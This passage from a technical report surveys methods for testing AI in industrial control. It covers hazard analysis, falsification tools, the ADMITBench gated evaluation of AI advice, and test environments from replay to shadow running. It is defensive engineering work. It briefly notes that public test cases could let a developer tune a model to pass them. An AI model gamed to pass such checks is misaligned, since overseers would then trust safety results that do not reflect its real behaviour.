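| 60 | 200 °C | The trip acts |
| 110 | 220 °C | The reactor reaches the hazard if the trip has failed |

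At 35 minutes, the AI's display shows 176 °C with 98% confidence. The confidence is high because 176 °C is common in the training data, so it does not indicate how old the reading is. Faced with two different temperatures, the busy operator trusts the AI's because of its high confidence and dismisses the alarm as a sensor fault. The AI, the PLC, the alarm and the gateway have all worked to specification, but the trip is now the reactor's only remaining protection.

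Each scenario leads to a requirement. Here, the requirement could be that the PLC switches to full cooling if the AI's temperature reading is more than five minutes old. The reading's age has to come from the sensor's own timestamp, because the gateway may put the current time on each repeated reading. The matching test freezes the reading at 176 °C just after the AI has cut the coolant, occupies the operator with another unit, and checks that the true temperature stays below 190 °C.

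### Which method finds more?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Three groups of seven students analysed the software of a train-door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used each method once, each time on a different system, to write software safety requirements.

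| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA ranked first on both measures but took the longest. It produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in total, but about 10% more per hour of work.

The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that each requirement counted towards only one method. If so, the column compares the lengths of the lists. It does not show how many real requirements each method missed, or whether a fault tree revealed anything that STPA did not. The second column may favour STPA, because the researchers took part of their classification from a book by Leveson. The study had only nine group reports, three for each method, and few of the students had any background in safety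 analysis.

In a case study cited by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aircraft industry's usual methods on a wheel brake. STPA identified hazards that the other methods missed, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. One would expect STPA to find hazards of this kind, though the comparison came from the method's own developer.

Researchers disagree about which method suits systems with learned components. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) extends HAZOP, which it describes as easier to carry out and clearer to communicate than STPA. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) extends STPA, which it describes as arguably more effective for complex systems.

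A plant can use STPA and a fault tree together. STPA identifies dangerous combinations but gives no probabilities, so the plant can use the fault tree to show that the reactor reaches the hazard only once in 10,000 years. The tree must include the right events for this, and STPA is a good way to find any that are missing.

### Too many combinations

A full analysis of the reactor might identify 8 network conditions, 6 operator states, 10 process modes and 5 versions of the AI model that matter. Testing every combination would take 8 × 6 × 10 × 5 = 2,400 runs. The scenario above takes almost two hours to reach 220 °C. At two hours a run, the full set would take 200 days of round-the-clock testing.

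Pairwise testing reduces the number of runs by requiring only that every two values from different lists occur together at least once. For example, "stale reading" must occur at least once with "busy operator" and at least once with "start-up". Each run has one process mode and one network condition, so covering every pairing of the 10 modes and 8 conditions takes at least 10 × 8 = 80 runs. Testers run each mode once with each network condition, and rotate the operator states and model versions so that the same 80 runs cover all the other pairs. This takes about a week.

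Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The frozen-reading scenario needs a stale reading, a busy operator and a process mode in which the contents are warming back to 180 °C. Those three lists have 8 × 6 × 10 = 480 combinations, and the 80 runs include only 80 of them. Unless someone deliberately includes the dangerous combination, the chance that the runs cover it is one in six. If only one version of the model behaves this way, the chance is one in 30. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 480 runs, or 40 days.

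A tester who has done the hazard analysis can add the known dangerous combinations to the 80 runs. Pairwise testing then checks for interactions the analysts did not foresee, but it cannot include a condition missing from the lists. It also treats "stale reading" as a single condition, whether the reading is two minutes or an hour old.

### Fault injection

Fault injection means deliberately introducing a fault, such as a lost message or a false reading, to see how the system responds. The tester chooses the fault, where to introduce it, when it starts and how long it lasts, then compares the result with a fault-free run. The CALF experiment injected faults by adding delay and loss to a controller's Wi-Fi link. A reliance drill applies the same idea to an AI assistant's advice.

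The test result can depend on when the fault starts and how long it lasts. If the tester freezes the reactor's temperature reading during steady running at 180 °C, the AI keeps the coolant at 100 litres a minute, which is the right amount, and the reactor passes however long the freeze lasts. If the tester freezes the reading at 176 °C, just after the AI has cut the coolant, the contents start to overheat. A 20-minute freeze still causes no alarm, because the true temperature has reached only 184 °C when the readings return, and the AI corrects it.

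What a test covers also depends on where the tester introduces the fault. A tester who overwrites the temperature inside the AI's server learns how the AI responds to a wrong value. To learn whether the system detects old data before the AI uses it, the tester has to introduce the fault earlier, at the sensor or the gateway.

### Requirements as margins

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on values that change over time. It also gives each run a score that, unlike a pass-or-fail result, shows how close the run came to failing. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its size is the margin.

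"The temperature stays at or below 200 °C for two hours" becomes

G[0, 120] (T ≤ 200),

where T is the temperature, G means "at all times", and the brackets give the period in minutes. The score is 200 minus the highest temperature in that period. A run that peaks at 196 °C scores +4, and one that peaks at 202 °C scores −2.

A few rules are enough to score more complicated requirements:

| Expression | Meaning | Score |
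|---|---|---|
| T ≤ 200 | True at this moment | 200 − T |
| A and B | Both are true | The lower of the two scores |
| G[a, b] A | A is true throughout the period | The lowest score of A in the period |
| F[a, b] A | A is true at some point in the period | The highest score of A in the period |

For instance, engineers may accept brief rises above 190 °C if the temperature returns within ten minutes:

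G[0, 120] F[0, 10] (T ≤ 190).

To score a run, a program finds the lowest temperature in every ten-minute stretch and subtracts the highest of these lows from 190. For example, the temperature in one run might rise steadily from 190 °C to 196 °C in ten minutes and fall steadily back in the next ten. It stays at or above 193 °C for the middle ten minutes, so the run scores −3. The same run scores +4 on the first requirement.

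The score covers only what the requirement states. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 in that time and scores +0.4, even though the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. Similarly, the score for a reactor requirement that covers only the first hour could miss a slow temperature rise.

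Units can also distort a score. If a requirement combines a temperature margin of 4 °C with a flow margin of 5 litres a minute, the "and" rule takes the smaller number, 4, although the two are not comparable. Engineers usually have to rescale the margins before combining them.

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a run with a negative score. A program chooses the inputs, simulates the run, calculates its score and uses it to choose the next inputs. It stops when it finds a violation or reaches a limit on the number of simulations.

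For the frozen reading, the inputs could be the temperature at which it freezes and how long it stays frozen. Suppose the reading freezes at 176 °C after the AI has cut the coolant. A 20-minute freeze lets the true temperature reach 184 °C and scores +16, because that is 16 °C below the 200 °C limit. A 40-minute freeze scores +8. Since longer freezes score lower, the program tries longer ones and finds a violation at just over 60 minutes. With pass-or-fail results, the 20- and 40-minute freezes would both have passed, and the program would have had no indication of which length to try next.

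If the search begins with a reading frozen at 180 °C, every freeze length scores +20, so a program that adjusts only the length will get stuck. Search programs can also stall like this on AI controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that existing falsification tools were inadequate for these controllers.

In *Mosaic*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) present MOSAIC, a method designed to get past such sticking points. They first ran 20,000 random simulations of each AI-controlled system. They reduced the system's state to three numbers, divided each number's range into ten intervals, and counted how often the system moved between the cells of the resulting grid. They also marked the cells that contained unsafe states, producing a rough map of where the system is likely to go next. MOSAIC adjusts an input step by step to lower its score. If the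 map shows that an input has more than an 80% chance of leading to an unsafe cell within ten steps, MOSAIC saves it as a starting point for further search.

The comparison covered nine AI controllers for a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply and a chemical reactor that gives off heat, in 16 combinations of controller and requirement. Each method ran 30 times on each combination, and MOSAIC did best on 13 of the 16. The table gives totals for the ten cruise-control combinations.

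| Method | Runs that found a violation, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Random inputs | 24 |
| Breach, an established falsification tool | 86 |
| MOSAIC without the map | 112 |
| MOSAIC | 144 |

MOSAIC's lead is smaller than its 13 wins suggest. In several cases it beat the next method by only one or two runs out of 30. The simulation counts that Xie and colleagues report for each search also seem to exclude the 20,000 they used to build the map. On the easier problems, those random simulations probably already included violations.

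With one of the chemical reactor's two AI controllers, random inputs found a violation in all 30 runs, while Breach found one in only 18. With the other controller, random inputs and Breach each succeeded once, while MOSAIC without the map succeeded 12 times. No single search method is therefore reliable for every controller, even in the same plant. The reactor's requirement concerned the concentration of a chemical, not a dangerous temperature, so these violations were failures of control quality rather than accidents.

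Later tools find safety violations faster. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) presents Synthify, which uses a simpler program that approximates the AI controller to guide its search. On eight control systems, Synthify had an 83.5% higher success rate than the established tool PSY-TaLiRo with the same number of trials, and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster. The violations it found were also more varied, which helps engineers because many versions of the same failure lead to only one repair.

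LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model to choose the inputs. It gives the model the requirement, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of recent simulations. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 standard problems when compared with the best tools from a 2025 competition. On six problems, it found a violation with its first simulation in every run.

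Much of this result came from the variable names. In the car example, a smaller model that received only numbered inputs needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. With the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed", it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. The model could infer that full throttle and no braking would make the car go fast. The problems are public, so the models may also have seen them in training.

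The results were much weaker on neural-network controllers. The table gives the number of runs out of ten that found a violation, followed by the average number of simulations in the successful runs. FReaK, the best tool in the competition on all four problems, learns a simplified model of the system and calculates which inputs come closest to a violation.

| Problem | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier | Random inputs |
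|---|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, first requirement | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) |
| Neural controller, second requirement | 10 (30.9) | 0 | 0 |
| Neural controller, third requirement | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Steam condenser with a neural controller | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

On the first requirement, the language model did worse than random inputs. To save money, the researchers limited it to 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the other tools. That limit does not explain the first result, because random inputs needed fewer than 40 simulations on average, but it may have affected the results on the other requirements. A newer or larger model might also do better, as gpt-5-mini did on several problems that the smaller models failed to solve.

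The steam condenser is the closest of these systems to an industrial plant. Random testing found no violation in ten searches, while FReaK found one in every run. Engineers who used only random inputs might have concluded that the controller was safe.

### Testing AI that advises in words

An AI that writes advice for an operator needs a different kind of test, because its output is text, which a simulator cannot run directly. Graders often check whether the model identified the fault, but a model can correctly report that the reactor is losing cooling and then recommend an action that breaks a procedure or comes too late.

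*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. Its evaluation framework converts the model's answer into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis and the evidence for it, the checks already made, the model's authority and confidence, and how to undo the action. A wrong or incomplete diagnosis can still lead to an acceptable action, such as holding the plant steady and calling an engineer.

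The same action may be acceptable from one system but not from another, so the framework has three levels of authority. At A0, the model may explain, recommend checks and suggest calling someone more senior, but it may not issue direct instructions to change the plant. At A1, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2, it may propose actions within a fixed set and a fixed operating range. Poor data or abnormal conditions can reduce a model's authority during an incident, but a claim of urgency in the model's output cannot increase it.

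Each record then has to pass five gates. The failures in the last column use the imaginary reactor.

| Gate | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | It names a valve that does not exist |
| T1 | Is the evidence sound and current? | It relies on the frozen reading of 176 °C |
| T2 | Does the model understand the hazard well enough to justify the action, or else hand the decision to someone who does? | It treats a loss of cooling as a nuisance alarm |
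| T3 | Do its authority and the plant's procedures allow the action? | At level A0, it instructs the operator to open a valve |
| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | The standby pump would start too late |

For T4, the plant profile or the evaluator's settings fix how far ahead to check, so the model cannot choose a period too short for a delayed consequence to appear. Fixed rules and plant simulations determine the results of all five gates, and no other language model is used as a judge.

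A record that fails any gate is ineligible and receives no overall score. One that passes all five receives a weighted average of five scores between 0 and 1:

0.15 s₁ + 0.15 s₂ + 0.20 s₃ + 0.30 s₄ + 0.20 s₅.

The first four scores measure how well the record did on tiers T1 to T4, and s₅, for T5, measures how useful the action is compared with other eligible actions. The final tier, T6, keeps an audit trail and doesn't affect the score.

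Two invented answers show why a failed gate has to rule out a record entirely. The first diagnoses the cooling loss perfectly but proposes an effective action that the model has no authority to propose. Under a plain average, it would score 0 for T3 and 1 for everything else, a total of 0.80. The second is less certain and recommends checking the coolant pump and calling the shift supervisor. It passes every gate with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 1, 0.9 and 0.5, a total of 0.78. The plain average would rank the forbidden action first, while ADMITBench excludes it.

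Release 0.1.0, from August 2026, covers two plant profiles, a jacket-cooled reactor and a distillation column. The column profile includes a case in which the model lacks the authority to act and has to refer the decision to someone else. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, wrote both profiles themselves and have yet to publish verified results for leading language models. The test cases are public, so a developer could tune a model to pass them. The team plans to try the framework next on the Tennessee Eastman plant, the chemical-plant simulation that Podder and colleagues used.

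A pass in the framework means only that one proposed action met the rules in one version of one profile. It does not prove that any plant is safe, and a dangerous action can pass if the rules leave out a hazard. The framework also does not measure how operators respond to the advice. Misra and colleagues say that it does not replace a HAZOP, operator training or a functional safety assessment.

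## Which test environments exist, and what can each represent?

To test what happens when a temperature reading is frozen, engineers need the reading, an AI model that uses it, and a real or simulated reactor that warms up. Gardiner, Craggs and colleagues (2019), who spent five years designing and building industrial testbeds, cite safety and plant operations as reasons researchers cannot evaluate their work on live systems. Engineers instead use test environments that combine real and modelled parts.

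| Environment | What is real | What is modelled or missing | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed data | Past readings | Any response to the AI | Wrong answers to past events | The effects of the AI's own actions |
| Process simulation | The AI model | Process, controllers, network | Slow build-ups, rare upsets | Software and timing faults |
| Production software on a simulated plant | AI server, gateway software, operator screens | Process, controller hardware | Errors in units, timestamps and settings | Weaknesses of particular devices |
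| Linked simulators | Often only the software under test | Process, network and other systems, each in its own program | Trouble that spreads between systems | Events between two data exchanges |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Controllers, network switches | Process, sensors, valves | Overload, restarts, true timing | Sticking valves, unmodelled physics |
| Physical testbed | A small working process | Full size, dangerous materials, age | Misbehaving valves, sensors and flows | The real plant's layout |
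| Digital twin | Data from one particular plant | The process | Where plant and model disagree | Conditions the plant has never been in |
| Shadow running | The plant, its data and its network | Any effect of the AI on the plant | Bad or missing live data | The consequences of the AI's decisions |

The rows are ordered roughly from cheapest to most realistic, but the best choice depends on the claim being tested. A simple simulation has enough fidelity to show that 60 litres of coolant a minute is too little for the imaginary reactor. Even a full-size copy of the reactor would be unsuitable for testing network overload if its network carried less traffic than the plant's.

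### Replaying recorded data

In a replay test, engineers feed recorded readings to the AI and compare its output with what the operators did or with labels that mark known events. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) reviews public datasets from water, power, gas, rail and manufacturing systems. Most are for testing intrusion detection software, so their labels mark attacks. A team that wants to test an AI on sticking valves or drifting sensors will usually need its own plant's records.

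One of the best-known datasets comes from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. Goh, Adepu and colleagues recorded the plant in normal operation and under attack, and describe the data in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. In December 2023, iTrust, the research centre that runs SWaT, recorded it together with a second testbed for 105 hours of normal operation. Water flowed from one to the other for the last 100 hours. Such a recording is useful for counting false alarms, but by the statistical rule used earlier, a detector that raises none in 105 hours could still average one about every 35 hours.

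Replaying recorded data cannot show the effects of the AI's decisions. Suppose the operators kept the reactor's coolant flow at 100 litres a minute when the AI would have chosen 60. The recorded temperature stays at 180 °C whatever the AI proposes, so the test never exposes the AI to the warming its choice would have caused.

### Simulating the process

A process simulation responds to the AI. The standard one for chemical plants is the Tennessee Eastman process. The engineers Downs and Vogel presented it in 1990 to give academics a problem with the difficulties of a real plant. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas to the reactor, and a stripper that purifies the product. The reactor is unstable unless something controls its cooling, and the recycled gas carries a disturbance in one vessel to the others.

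*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) used a revised version with 50 internal variables, 41 noisy measurements and 12 actuators. The program calculates the plant's state every 1.8 simulated seconds. It shuts the plant down if the reactor exceeds 175 °C or 3,000 kilopascals, or if a vessel gets too full or too empty.

Language models supervised the plant's basic controllers in runs of 48 simulated hours. They could change setpoints, switch on prepared control functions or start approved procedures, but could not move valves directly. Before a change to setpoints or controls took effect, a program simulated the next six hours with and without the change and blocked it if it clearly made matters worse.

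Three of the 156 runs ended in a shutdown, between 11.6 and 22 hours after the start. In each, a series of individually acceptable changes gradually upset the level in the stripper. One of these runs began with a disturbance that the basic controllers would have handled alone. The plant's full set of conventional controls caused no shutdowns in the same situations. A six-hour test would have missed all three shutdowns. Long runs are much easier to repeat in simulation than on equipment.

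The six-hour check was also better in the simulation than it could be in a plant, because it started from an exact copy of the simulated plant and knew which disturbance was active. In a small pilot on four scenarios, Alhazmi replaced this check with a model that did not know about the disturbance. The share of time that the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator fell from 100% to 84.5%.

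The output of the original Tennessee Eastman code changed with the solver or the time step, so two teams could run the same test and get different results. A test report should therefore state the solver, the time step and the version of the code.

Grid2Op, an open-source platform from the French grid operator RTE, is a common test environment for power grids. At each step, usually five simulated minutes, an AI receives the load on every line and can switch lines on or off, rearrange connections in substations or change how much power stations generate. The program then calculates the new power flows and disconnects lines that stay overloaded, which can overload other lines and cause a cascade of disconnections.

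Grid2Op calculates a steady state at each step and does not model voltage and frequency swings that last seconds. It also passes the grid's state directly to the AI, so a silent alarm failure like the one in Ohio in 2003 would occur only if testers added it.

### Adding the production software

The next step is to keep the simulated process but connect it to the software the plant will use. Engineers often run each program in a container, which packages it with everything it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same computer. *ICS-SimLab* (2025) is one example. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh describe a version of the Tennessee Eastman process that works with virtual or physical PLCs and supports several industrial protocols, the agreed formats in which devices exchange data.

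This kind of set-up could have caught the faulty gateway that changed a setpoint of 100 litres a minute to 60. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, sends numbers without units, so the units have to come from the gateway's settings. A simulation that passes the setpoint directly from the AI to the PLC leaves out the gateway, so it can't reveal this error. A test with production software can reveal it only if it also uses the plant's own settings.

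A virtual PLC may run the same program as the real one, but on a much faster processor. If it stays responsive under heavy traffic, that is weak evidence that a 15-year-old controller with a small memory would too.

### Keeping linked simulators in step

Specialists usually write separate simulators for the process, the network and the power supply. Co-simulation runs them together and passes values between them. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is an open standard that gives every model the same basic functions, so one coordinating program can set its inputs, move it forward in time and read its outputs. HELICS, a tool from US national laboratories, coordinates many simulators. Each simulator requests to advance to a certain time, and HELICS grants the request once no other simulator can still send it a message dated before that time.

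These tools keep the clocks consistent, but the engineers still choose how often the simulators exchange values. A poor choice can create a fault that the plant does not have. Take the pressure loop from earlier, in which the controller corrects an error x at a rate of kx, with k = 0.5 per second. Without any delay, the real loop is stable. Now put the vessel and the controller in separate simulators that run at the same time and exchange values every h seconds. During each interval, the vessel uses a correction based on the reading from one exchange earlier:

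xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − kh xₙ₋₁

Trying a solution of the form zⁿ gives z² − z + kh = 0. When kh is above 1/4, both roots have magnitude √(kh), so the swings grow if kh is above 1. With k = 0.5, this happens when h exceeds 2 seconds. If the simulators exchange values every 3 seconds, the pressure swings grow by a factor of √1.5, or about 22%, per exchange. An engineer might then redesign a controller that works well.

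Running the simulators in turn, so that the controller always has the latest reading, raises the limit to 4 seconds but takes longer. A simpler check is to halve the interval and repeat the test. If the result changes much, the interval was too long. Long intervals can also hide faults, because a half-second loss of signal may begin and end between two exchanges.

### Connecting real controllers

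In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the reactor and produces the electrical signals its sensors would send. The real PLC reads them through its normal inputs and sends a valve command back to the simulation. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh's survey lists four hardware-in-the-loop testbeds, two of them for power systems.

The simulator now has to run in real time. If the PLC reads its inputs every 10 milliseconds (ms), the simulator must calculate each 10 ms of reactor time in less than 10 ms. When a calculation takes too long, the PLC receives an old reading, and any odd behaviour that follows comes from the test rig. Engineers should record these overruns and discard the affected runs.

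A hardware test could reproduce the Browns Ferry failure, in which network traffic disabled the pump controllers, because the weakness was in the devices. The rig would need the same model of controller with the same internal software, which may mean buying old equipment second-hand. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh note that most testbeds cover only some of the devices and suppliers found in industry, and that plants mix old and new technology. In their table, 19 of 24 testbeds support the Modbus/TCP protocol, but only one supports PROFINET and only one EtherCAT, both of which are common in factories.

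The rig also has to reproduce the plant's network. A network emulator sits between two real devices and delays, drops or reorders their messages. Setting it to average values is easy but can leave out the events the test needs to include. An emulator set to 5.5 ms, the average delay of the encrypted Wi-Fi link described earlier, would never set off a 65 ms watchdog timer, even though the real link's longest delay exceeded 65 ms.

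Averages are misleading for losses too. Suppose the reactor's AI sends a setpoint every minute, and the PLC switches to full cooling after ten minutes without one. If the emulator drops 2% of messages at random, the chance of losing any given run of ten messages is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. But thirteen 15-minute outages a week also add up to a loss of about 2%, and each would trigger full cooling. Engineers can avoid this mistake by recording delays and losses at the plant, including during its busiest hours, and replaying them in their original order. The recording will still omit the traffic that the AI adds.

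### Small working plants

A physical testbed runs water through real valves, which can leak or stick in ways that nobody modelled, whereas simulated valves behave only as programmed.

The SWaT testbed opened in 2015 and treats about 19 litres of water a minute, according to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*. Its six stages store the raw water, disinfect it and adjust its acidity, filter it, remove chlorine with ultraviolet light, push it through fine membranes, and clean the filters. Industrial PLCs control the process over wired and wireless links, operator screens display it, and an archive stores the readings. Researchers can load their own programs into the PLCs.

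WaDi (often written WADI) opened a year later and distributes water instead of treating it. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists two tanks for raw water, two raised reservoirs, six tanks that represent consumers and one that collects the returned water. The testbed handles about 38 litres a minute and can imitate leaks and sudden pressure surges. It communicates over mobile-phone links as well as cables. SWaT can supply WaDi with treated water, so researchers can study how a fault in one affects the other.

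SWaT treats about 27 cubic metres of water a day at full flow, far less than a town needs. Its small tanks fill and empty quickly, and its equipment is close together. Whether a SWaT result applies to another plant therefore depends on much more than both having pumps and tanks (Park, Paul and colleagues, 2026, *XPhysICS*).

SWaT always treats water, but some facilities let users rearrange the equipment for each experiment. SPHERE, a public US research facility, is building one with National Science Foundation funding. In *SPHERE CPS Enclave*, Paul, Jamjampour and colleagues (2025) demonstrated its industrial section with a water-treatment process. Users set up the controllers and screens, run the process normally, introduce faults, and collect matching records from the controllers, the network and the process. They can add simulated equipment to represent a larger plant.

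The magazine ;login: (2024) reported plans for several complete industrial set-ups in SPHERE, including a power plant and an oil and gas pipeline. In a March poster, Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues (2026) listed 15 industrial PLCs and described the industrial section as still in development. SPHERE was serving about 150 researchers and 1,000 students and teachers across all its sections in its trial phase.

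### Linking distant testbeds

No single site has every kind of equipment, so some researchers connect testbeds in different places. In these federated testbeds, each site keeps control of its own equipment but takes part in a shared experiment. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) describes a power-system testbed in Illinois designed to connect with others across the country.

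In *Federated Cybersecurity Testbed as a Service (FCTaaS)*, Dean, Lin and colleagues (2026) linked six testbeds, including a water system and a model car in Arizona, operator software on a cloud service, and a source of hostile traffic in France. Each testbed's owner decides who may use it and when. For an approved experiment, the framework reserves the equipment, sends each site its settings and connects the sites through an encrypted private network.

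The software raised the water controller's processor and memory use by less than one percentage point, but distance between sites added substantial delay. In the water experiment, messages took less than 1 ms on one local network and averaged 137 ms when the sites were linked. In separate measurements, round trips averaged about 6 ms within Arizona, 48 ms to Oregon and 147 ms to France.

A delay of 147 ms is negligible for the reactor's temperature and well within the pressure loop's limit of 3.1 seconds. But a safety connection with a 65 ms watchdog would stop its machine at once, because each message needs a reply from the other site. Dean and colleagues accept that linked testbeds represent time-critical systems poorly, and they gave their own water system the lowest of three fidelity grades in this arrangement. They report average delays but not how much they varied, which engineers would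 need to know before testing a control loop across these sites.

During one of their overload tests, the operator software lost contact with the water controller, but the framework still showed the water testbed as online because its status messages did not depend on the control messages getting through. A test that relied on the online status would have recorded the system as healthy, as the restart check did in Ohio.

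Testers can avoid the delay by keeping each fast loop at a single site and sending only slow information, such as the AI's setpoints, between sites.

### Digital twins and shadow running

A digital twin is a model of a particular plant that engineers keep up to date with data from that plant, but the term is often used loosely. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh surveyed 20 digital twins and classed only two as connected to real industrial equipment, five as combining virtual models with hardware, and 13 as software only. They rate the realism of digital twins as "very high", above that of physical testbeds, but that rating should not be assumed for a model without current data from its plant.

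*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested learned controllers on a digital twin of a papermaking process with 18 sensors and 3 actuators. The researchers checked the twin against held-out production records, comparing the spread of each value, how strongly each reading depended on earlier ones, and how the process responded to a sudden change. They then added sensor noise, delay and drift. Their method concentrates tests on conditions close to the boundary between success and failure. It approves the controller, rejects it, or, if the evidence is unclear, leaves the process to a conventional controller.

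Across this twin and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the controllers the method approved were unacceptable, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method needed 152 simulated runs per controller, while testing a grid of conditions took 400. The study also used the simulations to judge which controllers were unacceptable, so the 4.4% does not include mistakes caused by errors in the twin. The limits in the papermaking case concerned the paper's weight and moisture, not danger to people.

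In shadow running, the AI receives live readings from the real plant and calculates what it would do, but its outputs go only to a log. The hotel air-conditioning system described earlier ran this way. (Alhazmi uses "shadow rollout" for something different, the six-hour simulated check.) Shadow running is good for finding sensors that drop out at night, wrong labels in the plant's database and raw materials that the training data did not include.

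Shadow testing runs the AI alongside the existing controls without carrying out its decisions, so, like replay, it does not show what those decisions would have done. This can make an AI look better than it is. If it wrongly proposes cutting the reactor's coolant to 60 litres a minute, the existing controls keep the temperature at 180 °C and the mistake looks harmless. It can also make an AI look worse than it is. If the contents are at 176 °C and the operators choose to leave them there, the AI may propose less and less coolant to warm them because its earlier proposals had no effect.

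Shadow running can also miss rare events. The imaginary reactor loses its cooling once in ten years on average, so six months of shadow running has only about a 5% chance of including such a loss. Engineers still have to simulate rare upsets.

### A place for the operator

A test that includes a human operator has to run in real time. In the frozen-reading scenario, the alarm sounds after 35 minutes, and skipping to that point would remove the wait that makes an operator slow to react. The screens, alarm sounds and response times should match those in the control room. If the screen refreshes every second on the test rig but every ten seconds in the plant, the operator will notice trouble sooner in the test.

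The operator also needs sources of information besides the AI. Mussi and colleagues describe grid engineers who try out solutions in a simulator before acting, coordinate with field crews and neighbouring grids, and consider weather forecasts and planned maintenance. They must also know which equipment is available, since some of it needs time to recover before switching again. A test that provides only the AI's screen makes people depend on the AI more than they would at work.

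### Building a test environment for the reactor

The owner of the imaginary reactor could begin with cheap tests and add real equipment one stage at a time. The guidance from CISA and its partners also advises testing before AI controls a live process.

| Stage | Set-up | Test | Failure path it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | A year of plant records and the AI | Compare its setpoints with the operators' | Poor choices with the alternative raw material |
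| 2. Process simulation | A simulated reactor, PLC and trip | Freeze the reading at 176 °C after the AI cuts the coolant | The AI overheats the reactor while its reading looks normal |
| 3. Production software | The real AI server and gateway software, with the plant's settings | Send known setpoints; stop new readings | 100 litres becomes 60; an old reading gets a new timestamp |
| 4. Hardware-in-the-loop | The same PLC and switches as in the plant, with recorded network delays | Add traffic, restart devices, cut the network | The PLC stops responding, or returns with an old setpoint |
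| 5. Operator | A copy of the control-room desk | Repeat the freeze during trouble on another unit | The operator believes the AI and dismisses the alarm |
| 6. Small physical rig | A heated water vessel with a real jacket, valve and sensors | Make the valve stick; let scale build up | Good control hides a fault until the valve is fully open |
| 7. Shadow running | The live plant, with the AI's outputs disconnected | Log its proposals through start-ups and changes of raw material | Live data that differ from every earlier test |

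Most tests should run in simulation. The 2,400 combinations calculated earlier would take 200 days in real time, but only two days on a simulator that runs 100 times as fast. The owner can then choose a few dozen of the worst cases to test on the hardware and a handful to test with the operators.

Repeating one test at several stages can reveal errors in the simulation. In the simulation, a temperature reading frozen at 176 °C for 20 minutes lets the true temperature reach 184 °C. If the same test gives 187 °C with the real PLC and gateway, something in the real equipment takes longer than it does in the model. The engineers should find the cause before they trust the simulation's other results.

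Results from the water rig need careful interpretation because its electric heater can imitate the reaction's heat only as well as its programmers understand the reaction. Many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a heater with a fixed output would make the process look easier to control than it is.

Some faults can escape all seven stages. If an electrician has mistakenly wired the trip and the AI to the same temperature sensor, a rig built from the plant's drawings will still have two sensors and pass. Finding the mistake requires inspecting the actual wiring and testing the installed trip.

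### Keeping tests away from live equipment

A test setpoint of 60 litres a minute is harmless on a rig but dangerous if it reaches the plant's PLC. The surest protection is to have no cable or radio link between the rig and the plant. The test devices should also have different network addresses and passwords from the plant's devices. Otherwise, someone who plugs a laptop from the rig into the plant's network could send a test command to the live reactor. Different addresses make the rig slightly less like the plant, so engineers have to check the plant's addresses separately before start-up.

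Shadow running only needs data to leave the plant, so the connection can go through a data diode, a device that physically allows data through in one direction. The AI then cannot send a setpoint to the PLC even if someone leaves its output switched on by mistake. Many PLCs send readings only in response to a request, and the diode blocks requests from outside the plant, so a computer on the plant's side has to collect the readings and pass them on. It should take them from an existing archive where possible, because frequent requests could overload an old PLC.

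Engineers should test the barrier between the test environment and the plant before they test the AI. They can place a dummy controller on the plant's side, send it a command from the test side and confirm that nothing arrives. A network diagram is not enough, because staff may not know about every connection, as happened at Hatch.

Shared facilities also need barriers. *SPHERE* (Mirkovic, Balenson and colleagues, 2026) describes rules ranging from complete isolation to controlled contact with outside networks. Dean and colleagues encrypt the traffic between sites but acknowledge that this does not protect against a compromised computer at one of them. A plant joining such an experiment should therefore contribute a spare controller or a simulation and keep its working equipment off the shared network.

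### Cost and access

The most realistic environments are the hardest to get access to. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh list 24 testbeds and rate 8 as medium fidelity and 16 as high fidelity. Seven of the medium-fidelity testbeds are public or open source, compared with only 2 of the high-fidelity ones. The ratings are rough, and the table lists SPHERE as unavailable although it already has trial users, but the difference is large.

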